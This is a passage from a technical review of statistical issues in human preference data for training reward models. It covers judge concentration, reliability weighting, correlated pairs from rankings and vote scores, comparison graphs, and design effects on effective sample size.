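Here $y_{ij}$ is the outcome of attack $i$ by worker $j$, measured either by the worker's own rating of its success or by a reward model's harmlessness score. The term $b_{m(i)}$ is the effect of the model under attack, $h_{ij}$ measures how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and $z_j$ records whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk. The worker's baseline is $u_j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. A worker who is unusually good at attacks gets a high baseline, so their success no longer makes the models they attacked look weak. The main results held with these controls.

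That is reassuring about the comparison between models, though it was likely because the researchers had assigned workers to models at random. It is little evidence about reward models, since the analysis never tests whether a reward model trained on these workers predicts anyone else's preferences. One of its two outcome measures comes from a reward model trained on the red-teamers' own comparisons. If the 50 busiest workers had peculiar ideas about harm, the scores would reflect those ideas, and a baseline for each worker would not remove their influence.

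### The case for a few good judges

A small pool of judges is easier to train, question and pay properly. Anthropic put its selected workers in a shared chat channel, where they could report problems, and OpenAI did much the same. Bai and colleagues also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot checks.

Hata and colleagues provide the best evidence that prolific workers keep doing good work. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, average accuracy on image descriptions fell only from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end, and accuracy was about as stable on the other two types of task. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last ones with an average error of 3.4%, so a developer could find good workers early and rely on them for months. The workers' writing became slightly more repetitive,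 with the share of distinct two-word phrases in image descriptions falling from 82% to 78%.

Those jobs had checkable answers, however. A description either fits the image or doesn't, so a consistent worker is also consistently correct. A preference judge might be consistent only because they always favour bullet points. Screening and training can reduce careless errors, and collecting more judgements from the same people averages out the errors that remain, but neither shows a developer what other people prefer. A small, well-trained pool is therefore a good choice when quality has a clear standard, but riskier when reasonable people disagree.

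### Reliability is not volume

Newer methods use judges' identities to decide whose labels to trust. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one correct preference and that judge $k$ reports it with probability $\eta_k$, the judge's reliability. Their method alternates between two steps. First it estimates how likely each label is to be correct:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\, \eta_k}{p_i\, \eta_k + (1 - p_i)(1 - \eta_k)}$$

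Here $p_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to the preference in label $i$. The method then trains the model to match these estimates, and sets each judge's reliability to the average $w_i$ over that judge's labels.

Suppose the model gives a labelled preference a probability of 0.2. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, then $w_i$ is 0.69, and training pulls the model's probability up towards 0.69. If the reliability is 0.6, then $w_i$ is 0.27 and the label hardly matters. An ordinary loss would pull the probability towards 1 in both cases. A judge with a reliability of 0.5 has no effect, however many labels they supply, because $w_i$ then equals $p_i$.

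A judge's reliability is an average over their labels, so it does not depend on how many labels they gave. But each label has its own term in the loss, so a prolific judge still has more terms. The next table shows each judge's share of the total pull on the model for four imaginary judges at the start of training, when the model gives both responses in every pair a probability of 0.5.

| Judge | Labels | Reliability | Ordinary loss | Reliability weighting | Equal weight per judge |
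|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.9 | 45% | 72% | 25% |
| B | 900 | 0.6 | 45% | 18% | 25% |
| C | 100 | 0.9 | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| D | 100 | 0.6 | 5% | 2% | 25% |

Reliability weighting reduces the influence of careless judge B, but it makes the dataset more dependent on judge A. Equal weighting divides the loss on each label by the number of labels its judge made. This removes the effect of volume, but it gives careless judge D as much influence as any other judge. The two methods solve different problems, and a developer could combine them.

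The assumption of one correct preference is also a problem when judges differ in taste. A judge with an unusual but consistent preference often disagrees with the model, so the method treats them as unreliable. It tends to treat prolific judges as more reliable, because the model has learned mostly from them. This bias follows from how the method works, but its size in practice is unknown. It could matter in MultiPref, where judges made opposing choices in 39% of pairs.

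Cao and colleagues' method still performed well on MultiPref. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another AI model picks the better response, adding reliability estimates for the 227 judges raised the win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% for a Llama model and from 26.4% to 28.8% for a Mistral model. Knowing who the judges were probably does not explain all of this gain, because the method also beat DPO on datasets without judge identities, where the researchers treated all labels as coming from one judge. Much of the benefit may come from discounting individual labels that look wrong.

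*ResponseRank* supports the same conclusion. It trains a reward model on signs of how strong each preference was, and it can group comparisons by judge so that a hesitant person's response times are compared only with that person's other response times. On MultiPref, grouping by judge did not help much. Response times worked poorly, and the judges' own ratings of preference strength improved the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A version that ignored who the judges were and measured how far the four judges of each pair agreed produced a clear gain of 3.0 points. This result supports using a large pool to have several people judge the same pair, which is different from using it to track each judge.

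PEBS uses identities in yet another way, by estimating how each judge uses the rating scale. It builds on a standard statistical technique called shrinkage, which blends an estimate from the judge's own data with the average over all judges. The judge's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between judges and $V$ is the uncertainty, also as a variance, of the estimate from this judge's data. Volume comes in through $V$, which shrinks as a judge supplies more labels. If $\tau^2$ is 1 and $V$ is 4 divided by the number of labels, a judge with four labels gets a weight of 0.5, and a judge with 100 labels gets 0.96. Here a large number of labels gives a judge a more accurate correction of their own, without giving them more say over anyone else's.

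Removing unreliable judges can change a dataset a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the least consistent judges from a set of harm ratings in *Position*, a paper on whether judges' answers reflect real preferences. This flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

### Matching a target population

A pool of judges can differ from the people who will use a model, even if the judges are reliable and weighted equally. Survey researchers correct for this kind of mismatch by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training data. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the judges. If a group makes up half the population but a third of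 the judges, its weight is 1.5, and the other two-thirds of the judges get a weight of 0.75. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 2 and 1, so the method copies each label from the smaller group once, making it appear twice in the training data.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated judges, half of whom were quicker to call a tweet offensive. They removed half of those judges' labels, trained a classifier on the remaining data and compared it with one trained on the full, balanced set. The imbalance hardly affected accuracy but worsened calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match the share of people who find a tweet offensive. Copying the underrepresented group's labels restored calibration nearly to the level of the balanced set. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying labels helped only on the tweets that divided opinion most.

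OpenAI's experiment measured accuracy, but a reward model can rank responses correctly for a new group of judges and still be poorly calibrated, getting the strength of their preferences wrong. This kind of error can affect the final language model because the last step of RLHF optimises against the scores themselves. The simulated judges within each group also differed only by chance. With real people, copying labels makes the dataset more dependent on whichever few members of a group happened to take part.

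*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that needs no information about the judges. It uses the preference pairs alone to infer which divisions of the judges into groups are possible, then trains a model to serve each group in proportion to its size. For example, if only 30% of judgements favour response A over response C, then people who like A best can account for at most 30% of those judgements. However, a group's share of judgements can differ from its share of people. When 20 people supply 80% of the data, a method that uses only the pairs cannot distinguish a widely held opinion from that of one prolific contributor.

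## Dependence between pairs that share a response

When one response appears in dozens of pairs, those pairs are not independent evidence. Their labels may all come from a single ranking or one set of vote scores, so an error about one response can change many labels at once. The reward model also trains on the same text repeatedly. If it gets a response's score wrong, perhaps because it scores answers in verse too low, the error affects every pair with that response. Judges can avoid shared labels by comparing each pair separately, but the repeated text and the model's errors remain.

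### Labels from one set of scores

SHP takes its labels from vote scores, and each reply has one score. Suppose that reply $i$ has a true quality $q_i$ and a score $s_i = q_i + e_i$. The error $e_i$ has variance $v$ and is independent of the other replies' errors. It might reflect which voters happened to open the thread. The label for a pair depends on the difference $s_i - s_j$, whose error is $e_i - e_j$, with variance $2v$. Two pairs that share reply $i$ also share $e_i$, so

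$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_i - e_j,\; e_i - e_k) = \operatorname{Var}(e_i) = v, \qquad \operatorname{Corr}(e_i - e_j,\; e_i - e_k) = \frac{v}{2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Pairs with no reply in common have a correlation of 0.

Reward models usually train on which reply won and ignore the margin, which weakens the correlation between pairs that share a reply. If three replies are equally good, the shared one has the highest score a third of the time and the lowest a third of the time. It therefore wins both its pairs or loses both two-thirds of the time, so the correlation between the two labels is 1/3.

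Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 40, 25, 12 and 5 votes. A leads the others by 15, 28 and 35 votes, and the remaining differences follow by subtraction. For example, B leads C by 28 − 15 = 13. In general, $K$ responses give only $K-1$ independent score differences, however many pairs a script lists.

The shared error matters most when estimating how a single reply compares with the others. The error in A's average lead over the $K-1$ other replies has variance $vK/(K-1)$, because $e_A$ is in every term and averaging doesn't reduce it. If every pair had its own independent error of variance $2v$, the variance of the average would be $2v/(K-1)$, which is smaller by a factor of $K/2$. In a thread with 50 replies, the 49 pairs that include A measure its average lead about as precisely as two independent pairs would.

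SHP's timing rule makes the labels more dependent on each other. The preferred reply in a pair is always the later one, so a thread's earliest reply is never preferred in any of its pairs, while the latest always is. According to Stanford's dataset card, scores are also public, and a high score attracts more upvotes. A chance early upvote can therefore grow into a large error in a reply's score, which affects every pair containing that reply.

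### How much information a ranking contains

Labels from one ranking are always consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. There are $K!$ ways to rank $K$ responses without ties, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Ranking four responses produces six labels, but together they carry at most 4.6 bits because there are only 24 possible orders. They carry less when some responses are obviously better than others, since the order is then partly predictable.

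Bits measure how unpredictable the labels are, not how precisely they determine the responses' scores. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, is useful for measuring that precision. In this model, the top response is drawn at random with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a response's score, the second is drawn from the rest by the same rule, and so on. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, calculate how much information such rankings carry about the scores. When all the responses are equally good, their formula implies that one ranking of $K$ responses carries as much information as $2(K - H_K)$ independent pairwise judgements spread evenly over the pairs, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$.

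| Responses ranked | Labels | Independent contrasts | Most bits possible | Equivalent fresh judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 214 | 91 |

The values in the last column can exceed the number of contrasts because a yes-or-no judgement carries less information than a contrast, which is a number. These values never reach two judgements per response, while the number of labels grows with the square of the number of responses.

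Developers often split a ranking into all its pairs and train as if the labels were independent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the estimated reward still converges to the true one as data accumulates in a simple setting, where the reward is a linear function of known features and rankings follow Plackett-Luce. But the $n$ in their error bound counts rankings, so 10,000 rankings of nine responses count as 10,000, not as 360,000 pairs. With a lot of data, training on the probability of the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate than training on the separate pairs. In this setting, dependence between the labels therefore makes the dataset less informative than its number of pairs suggests, but doesn't bias the reward model.

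*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that treating pairs from the same ranking as independent performs about as well as using the full ranking when rankings are complete, but the estimates can fail to converge when rankings are partial. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports simulations that drew random pairs from partial rankings. The estimates generally did not converge to the true scores when the pairs were weighted equally, but did when the weights were carefully chosen.

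Choosing one response out of four, as in Community Alignment, gives a partial ranking that does not cause this problem under the Plackett-Luce model. If the judge chose either A or B, the probability that the choice was A is the same as in a direct comparison between the two. However, the choice carries at most two bits of information but produces three pairwise labels.

### Fresh judgements

The correlation disappears if someone judges every pair afresh. To cover cases in between, add an error to each pair that belongs to that judgement alone, with variance $w$. The correlation between two pairs that share a response becomes

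$$\frac{v}{2v + w}$$

Vote scores have $w = 0$, which gives 1/2. Fresh, independent judgements have $v = 0$, so the labels are independent given the true scores. Six labels on four responses can then carry up to six bits, and can be inconsistent. Unlike labels from a ranking, which never form a cycle, fresh judgements of three equally good responses form one a quarter of the time (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse).

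Separate judgements by the same person may not be fully independent. A judge who overlooks a factual error in a response and remembers the response as good will probably favour it again in the next pair. That mistake is tied to the response, so it counts towards $v$. Using different judges for pairs that share a response prevents one person's mistake from affecting several of those pairs, although several judges may still overlook the same error.

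### Repeated text and the model's own errors

One pass over all the pairs from a ranking of $K$ responses trains the model on each response $K-1$ times. At the start of training, when the model scores every response equally, each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount. The total push on a response is therefore proportional to its wins minus its losses. This difference is 3, 1, −1 and −3 for four ranked responses, and ranges from 49 to −49 for fifty. The model gets a very strong signal about the exact wording of the best and worst responses, including wording unrelated to their quality.

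Labels from a ranking never contradict each other, so a model can fit all 1,225 labels in a fifty-reply thread by memorising 50 scores, which may not help it with another thread. Stanford's card says that overfitting is easy because the same comment appears in several preferences, and recommends training for fewer passes. OpenAI reported overfitting within a single pass over shuffled pairs. A model can't perfectly fit fresh labels that contradict each other this way, but it can still memorise roughly how often each response won.

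The model's errors are correlated in the same way as the vote scores. If the model scores response $i$ too high by $u_i$, its error on the difference between $i$ and $j$ is $u_i - u_j$. If the $u_i$ are independent and have equal variance, the errors on two pairs that share a response have a correlation of 1/2, however carefully the judges worked.

Political scientists call a similar problem dyadic dependence. In data on pairs of countries, a change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, allow errors to be correlated only when two pairs share a member. They simulated data in which each unit contributed an error to all its pairs and each pair also had its own error. Standard errors that ignored the shared members were far too small.

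One of their simulated samples had 50 units and 1,225 pairs, the same as an SHP thread at its limit. Under their assumptions, the plain average over those pairs has a standard error of 0.28, while the formula for independent data gives 0.05. Each pair shares a member with only 96 of the other 1,224, but these small overlaps add up because each unit's error affects 49 pairs. The simulation adds the two members' errors, whereas errors in two responses' scores subtract when the scores are compared. Adding errors better describes a reward model's accuracy, since a badly scored response tends to make its pairs wrong whichever side it is on.

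### Comparison graphs

A comparison graph has a point for each response and a line for each compared pair, so it shows which responses a collection method repeats. A full ranking of $K$ responses connects every point to every other, so each response appears in $K-1$ pairs, regardless of its quality.

When one good response is paired with several bad ones, the pairs form a star with the good response at the centre. Sencar and colleagues' dataset consists mostly of small stars. Its 5,386 pairs contain 2,357 distinct accepted responses and 5,329 distinct rejected ones, so an accepted response appears in 2.3 pairs on average and a rejected one in 1.01. Experts wrote most of the accepted responses, so their phrasing is repeatedly rewarded in training, and the model could learn to reward the phrasing instead of the content. The pairs in a star also don't compare the bad responses with each other.

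Disjoint pairs use each response once. Hajek and colleagues point out that when these pairs come from a single ranking under Plackett-Luce, their labels are independent, but using only disjoint pairs loses information. Two disjoint pairs from a ranking of four keep about half of the ranking's information (2 of 3.8 fresh judgements), and 25 pairs from a ranking of fifty keep a little over a quarter (25 of 91). In Hajek and colleagues' simulation with 1,024 equally good items, using pairs instead of very long rankings raised the squared error about fourfold.

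The graph's shape also affects how precisely we can estimate the difference between two responses that were never compared directly. Suppose that each independent judgement measures a difference with error variance $w$. Two bad responses in a star are two comparisons apart, so the estimate has variance $2w$. For responses at opposite ends of a chain of ten pairs, the variance is $10w$. If judges compare all $K$ responses with each other, it is $2w/K$. This example is the simplest case of a general point in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey, that precision depends on how connected and balanced the comparison graph is.

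If the graph splits into separate parts, the pairs alone give no basis for comparing responses in different parts. Preference datasets always split by prompt, so what a reward model learns from one prompt can affect its scores on another only through shared parameters. Extra pairs within a thread strengthen existing connections but add none between prompts.

### Pick-a-Pic's chain

Pick-a-Pic replaces only the losing image after each judgement, so a chain of 15 judgements without ties involves 16 images. Fifteen of them lose once and are removed, and the remaining image never loses. An image can therefore appear in more than one pair only by winning, and one that wins ten times in a row is the chosen image in ten pairs.

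Suppose that the user always picks the image they like more, and that new images are as good on average as earlier ones. The image that stays is then the best so far. In judgement $t$, the newcomer wins only if it is the best of $t+1$ images, which has probability $1/(t+1)$. Over 15 judgements, close to the dataset's average of 15.6 per prompt, about three different images win, compared with an average of eight if the user chose at random. The labels also become more predictable, because the newcomer wins the fifteenth judgement only one time in 16. Together, the 15 labels carry about 8.5 bits of information.

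Earlier choices determine which images are compared next, but this does not necessarily bias a reward model. If the error in each judgement is independent of errors in earlier judgements, the next pair depends only on labels already in the data. The joint probability of the labels is then the same product of Bradley-Terry terms as if the pairs had been fixed in advance, so the usual loss remains valid.

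A bias can arise when a user misjudges an image the same way in each comparison. For example, a user might fail to notice that a hand has six fingers and keep choosing that image, which then survives partly because of the mistake. Among 16 images of equal true quality, with normally distributed errors, the survivor's error is on average 1.8 standard deviations in its favour. The chain mostly repeats images that benefited from errors. A full ranking would put the same image on top, but it would repeat all 16 images equally, so errors that hurt an image would count as often as errors that helped one. This argument is a derivation, and the size of the bias in real data is unknown. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, valid statistical methods for adaptively collected comparisons are still largely an open problem.

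### Bounds for overlapping pairs

An average over all pairs in a sample of independent observations is a U-statistic. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, applies the theory of U-statistics to a setting much like vote scores, where each item has its own noisy score and a pair's label indicates which score is higher. The paper bounds how much worse a learned ranking rule can be than the best rule of its type. The bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of items, not pairs, and also holds for a rule learned from disjoint pairs alone. But using all pairs reduces the variance, which gives faster learning under extra conditions on the noise.

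A more general result covers any pattern of overlap. Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014), in *Learning from Networked Examples*, consider $n$ examples that may share objects, such as pairs that share responses. Let $z_i$ be a quantity that depends on pair $i$, for instance 1 if a given reward model orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{z}$ be its average over the $n$ pairs. Every $z_i$ has the same mean $\mu$ and is never further than $M$ from it. If no response appears in more than $\omega$ pairs, then for every $\epsilon > 0$

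$$P\big(\bar{z} \geq \mu + \epsilon\big) \leq e^{-k\,\epsilon^2 / (2M^2)}, \qquad k = \frac{n}{\omega}$$

Independent pairs have $\omega = 1$, so $n$ overlapping pairs get the same guarantee as $n/\omega$ independent ones.

The result assumes that the responses are independent of each other and that each label depends only on the two responses in its pair. Labels from vote scores satisfy these assumptions if each reply's noisy score is treated as part of the reply. The set of pairs must also not depend on the labels, so the result does not cover Pick-a-Pic's chain. The formula applies to a reward model that was not trained on these pairs. For a model fitted to the pairs by least squares, Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound with the same $n/\omega$ and an extra factor for the model's flexibility.

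The table applies the formula to 16 responses.

| Design | Pairs, $n$ | Most pairs sharing a response, $\omega$ | Independent pairs with the same guarantee, $n/\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 120 | 15 | 8 |
| One good response against 15 bad | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Disjoint pairs | 8 | 1 | 8 |

*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) traces an older bound to Janson. That bound depends only on which pairs overlap, not how they overlap, so it gives the three pairs among three responses the same guarantee as three pairs that all share one response, that of a single independent pair. The newer bound gives the three pairs among three responses the guarantee of 1.5 independent pairs.

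All the responses in a thread also share a prompt, so the table's figures cover new responses to that prompt, not new prompts. To cover new prompts, the prompt has to count as a shared object, and $\omega$ becomes the largest number of pairs on any one prompt. In the earlier example, 94 prompts have one pair each and one prompt has six, so the 100 pairs get the guarantee of only 17 independent ones. Dropping the six-pair prompt would improve the guarantee to that of 94 independent pairs.

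Wang and colleagues avoid this by weighting the examples so that the weights of those sharing any one object add up to at most 1. The total weight of all the examples then replaces $n/\omega$ in the bound. In the example, each of the six pairs gets a weight of 1/6 and the total is 95. When the prompt is the shared object, the best weights under this rule come from inverse-frequency weighting, which divides each pair's loss by the number of pairs its prompt has. The figure of 17 for unweighted data is a pessimistic worst-case guarantee. Even if the six pairs were exact copies of each other, the unweighted average would be as precise as an average over about 77 independent pairs.

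## Measuring concentration and the effective amount of data

The figure of 77 comes from a formula that works for any dataset with known counts. If prompt $p$ has $n_p$ pairs and the dataset has $n$ pairs in total, the effective number of prompts is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_p n_p\big)^2}{\sum_p n_p^2} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_p n_p^2}$$

If 94 prompts have one pair each and another prompt has six, the effective number of prompts is $100^2/(94 + 36) \approx 77$. A dataset with its pairs spread evenly over 77 prompts would be just as concentrated. Two pairs picked at random (with replacement) have about a one in 77 chance of sharing a prompt. The same formula works for threads, judges or any other source.

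A larger and more lopsided dataset helps to compare this measure with others:

| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Pairs | Sum of squared counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| 10 | 640 | 6,400 | 4,096,000 |
| **1,000** | | **10,000** | **4,135,600** |

The effective number of prompts is $10{,}000^2 / 4{,}135{,}600$, or about 24. The ten largest prompts contribute 99% of the sum of squares, so the other 990 hardly affect it.

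### Top shares and the Gini coefficient

The top 1% share is the proportion of pairs that the largest 1% of sources supply. Here that is ten prompts with 6,400 pairs, or 64%. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, compares every source with every other. With $S$ sources it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{p<q} |n_p - n_q|}{(S-1)\, n}$$

It is 0 when all sources are the same size and 1 when one source has everything. In the example it is 0.78.

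Both measures can miss extreme concentration at the top. Suppose one of the ten large prompts had 5,500 pairs and the other nine had 100 each. The top 1% share would still be 64% and the Gini coefficient would still round to 0.78, but the effective number of prompts would fall from 24 to about 3. This matters a lot for a reward model because one prompt would supply more than half of the data.

Even rough figures can put an upper bound on the effective number of judges. If 20 of HH's 115 judges made 80% of the comparisons, as in Anthropic's early review, the effective number is at most about 31. It reaches 31 only if those 20 judges did equal amounts of work and the other 95 also did equal amounts among themselves.

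All of these measures describe a dataset exactly, but they are unreliable as estimates of the wider source it samples, such as a forum. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, close to one of the estimates for pairs per thread on Reddit. The true top 1% share was 66%, but the average estimate was 41% in samples of 1,000, 49% in samples of 10,000 and 61% in samples of 100 million. Samples also underestimate the Gini coefficient. With the same exponent, Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, found an average of 0.71 in samples of 1,000, against a true value of 0.83.

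A small sample from a forum will therefore tend to look less concentrated than a large one from the same forum. Averaging over parts of a dataset also tends to understate concentration. Taleb and Douady proved that the top share of the whole is, in expectation, at least as large as the weighted average of the parts' top shares, so a weighted average across SHP's 18 subreddits would tend to be lower than the top share for all of SHP.

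### Estimating the tail exponent

The exponent $a$ of a Pareto tail would in principle describe the whole tail with one number. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend estimating it by maximum likelihood. For counts, a good approximation is

$$\hat{a} \approx \frac{t}{\sum_{p} \ln\!\big(n_p / (m - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)}$$

where $m$ is the count at which the tail begins and the sum runs over the $t$ sources with at least $m$ pairs. (Their exponent $\alpha$ equals $a + 1$.) The standard error is about $\hat{a}/\sqrt{t}$. Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes is more common and much worse. On 10,000 simulated counts with a true $a$ of 1.5, it gave about 0.5.

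Clauset and colleagues suggest using this method with at least 50 sources in the tail, and about 1,000 if the starting point $m$ also has to be estimated from the data. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) calculates that most estimates fall within 0.1 of the true value only with $400a^2$ or more sources, which is 900 when $a$ is 1.5. HH has 115 judges in total, too few to estimate their exponent precisely.

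The formula also gives an estimate when the data don't follow a power law. In the 10,000-pair example, starting the tail at 20 pairs gives $\hat{a} \approx 2.7$ with a standard error of 0.27. A Pareto distribution with that exponent would give the top 1% of prompts less than 6% of the pairs, but they actually have 64%.

Caps cause another error. If a collection script stops at 50 replies, a thread with 500 replies is recorded as having 50, and the tail looks lighter than it is. By the Pareto formula, if 10% of the threads in the tail are at the cap, the estimate is about 11% too high. Counting only the uncapped threads in the numerator corrects this. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009) covers a different case, where values above the limit are missing altogether. SHP doesn't fit either case exactly, because its filters remove some of the 50 comments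 after collection, so a capped thread can end up with any smaller number. For most preference datasets, the effective number of sources is easier to compute and interpret correctly than this estimate.

### The design effect

How much information the pairs carry depends on both the number of sources and how similar the pairs within each source are. If every pair on a prompt provided information unrelated to the others, sharing a prompt would make no difference. If they were all copies, 640 pairs on a prompt would carry only as much information as one pair.

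The within-cluster correlation $r$ (unrelated to the reward $r_\theta$) places a dataset between these extremes. For a quantity measured on each pair, such as the reward model's loss, $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts rather than differences between pairs on the same prompt. It is 0 when pairs on the same prompt are no more alike than pairs on different prompts, and 1 when pairs on the same prompt all have the same value.

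The design effect is the factor by which this similarity multiplies the variance of an average. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the quantity for one pair. The variance of the sum over all pairs contains $n$ terms of size $s^2$, one for each pair, and $\sum_p n_p(n_p - 1)$ terms of size $r s^2$, one for each ordered combination of two different pairs on the same prompt. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{s^2}{n}\, D, \qquad D = 1 + r\left(\frac{\sum_p n_p^2}{\sum_p n_p} - 1\right)$$

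The effective sample size is $n/D$. The term in brackets is the number of companions a randomly picked pair has on its own prompt. In the example, $\sum n_p^2 / \sum n_p$ is 413.6, so the average pair has about 413 companions, although the average prompt has only 10 pairs. With $r = 0.1$,

$$D = 1 + 0.1 \times 412.6 \approx 42, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{42.3} \approx 237$$

An average over these 10,000 pairs is as precise as one over 237 independent pairs.

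Using the mean number of pairs per prompt instead is a serious mistake here, because it would give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 5,300. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, recommend allowing for unequal clusters once the standard deviation of cluster size exceeds 0.23 times the mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 6.4 times the mean.

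The answer is very sensitive to $r$:

| $r$ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 7,079 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 1,951 |
| 0.05 | 21.6 | 462 |
| 0.1 | 42.3 | 237 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 80 |
| 1 | 414 | 24 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by four-fifths. The effective sample size is smallest at $r = 1$, where it equals the effective number of prompts.

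The 1,000 prompts are worth only 237 independent pairs because a plain average gives 64% of its weight to ten of them. Taking one pair from each prompt would give 1,000 independent pairs. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that any number of pairs from a single cluster is worth at most $1/r$ independent pairs. At $r = 0.1$, a prompt with 640 pairs is worth 9.9 independent pairs, while a prompt with 20 is worth 6.9. Capping or reweighting the prompts with the most pairs would therefore raise the effective sample size considerably.

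### Estimating the correlation from losses

A developer can estimate $r$ with a trained reward model. The losses should come from prompts that the model did not train on, since it may have memorised the large training prompts. An analysis of variance, which compares the spread between prompts with the spread within them, gives a ratio $F$. The correlation is then approximately

$$\hat{r} = \frac{F - 1}{F - 1 + m_0}, \qquad m_0 = \frac{n - \sum_p n_p^2/n}{S - 1}$$

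where $m_0$ is close to the mean number of pairs per prompt. In the example $m_0$ is 9.6, so an $F$ of 2.07 would give $r = 0.1$. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* uses the same formula, with the plain mean as $m_0$ and 20 hospitals as the clusters.

There is also a way to skip $r$. For each prompt, add up how far its pairs' losses $\ell_i$ lie from the overall mean $\bar{\ell}$, square that total, and compare the sum of these squares with the ordinary sum of squares:

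$$\hat{D} = \frac{\sum_p \big(\sum_{i \in p} (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})\big)^2}{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, tested a version of this on sentences grouped into 946 documents, using repeated sampling to find the right answer. The direct estimate was within 8% of that answer at all four settings. At two of them, the analysis-of-variance estimate made the effective sample size 23% and 31% too small. The direct estimate would be weaker in the 10,000-pair example, where it would depend almost entirely on ten totals.

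Two features of preference data can distort either estimate. The first is that datasets mix topics. One model's accuracy on SHP ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits, according to Stanford's dataset card, so two pairs from one cooking thread have similar losses partly because both are about cooking. This part of the similarity does not make the average less precise if the mix of subreddits is fixed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) handles a similar problem by computing the design effect within each group and pooling the results.

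Thread size may also be related to the losses, for example if long threads tend to be about controversial questions. Noonan examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, each with an estimated chance of success. The formula gave an effective sample size of 812, while resampling whole questions gave about 1,300. Questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower estimated chances of success, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

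Measured correlations for preference data are scarce. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, offers a distant comparison, since it measured model outputs rather than preferences. It had 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and the correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. The 0.1 in the worked example is an assumption.

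### Label noise, loss and gradients

A dataset has a different $r$ for each quantity measured on its pairs. For label noise, the quantity is whether a label differs from what most people would prefer. When the judgements are fresh and come from different people, this $r$ can be close to 0 even if hundreds of pairs share a prompt. Estimating it requires several judgements of the same pair, as in MultiPref.

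The loss also reflects how difficult the prompt is for the reward model. A question in a language the model handles badly will produce high losses on all its pairs, even if every label is correct. The $r$ for losses can therefore be large even when the $r$ for label noise is zero.

Even loss and accuracy can have different design effects, although a pair counts as wrong exactly when its loss is above 0.69. Noonan found a comparable gap in a model's scores on 11,873 reading questions grouped by paragraph. The scores had a correlation of about zero within paragraphs, but whether a score fell in the top 10% had a correlation of 0.064. In the 10,000-pair example, these correlations would give design effects of 1 and 27.

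Gradients matter most for training, since they determine how each pair changes the model. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x, y)$ and training is a logistic regression on feature differences. The gradient of one pair's loss with respect to the weights is then

$$g = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

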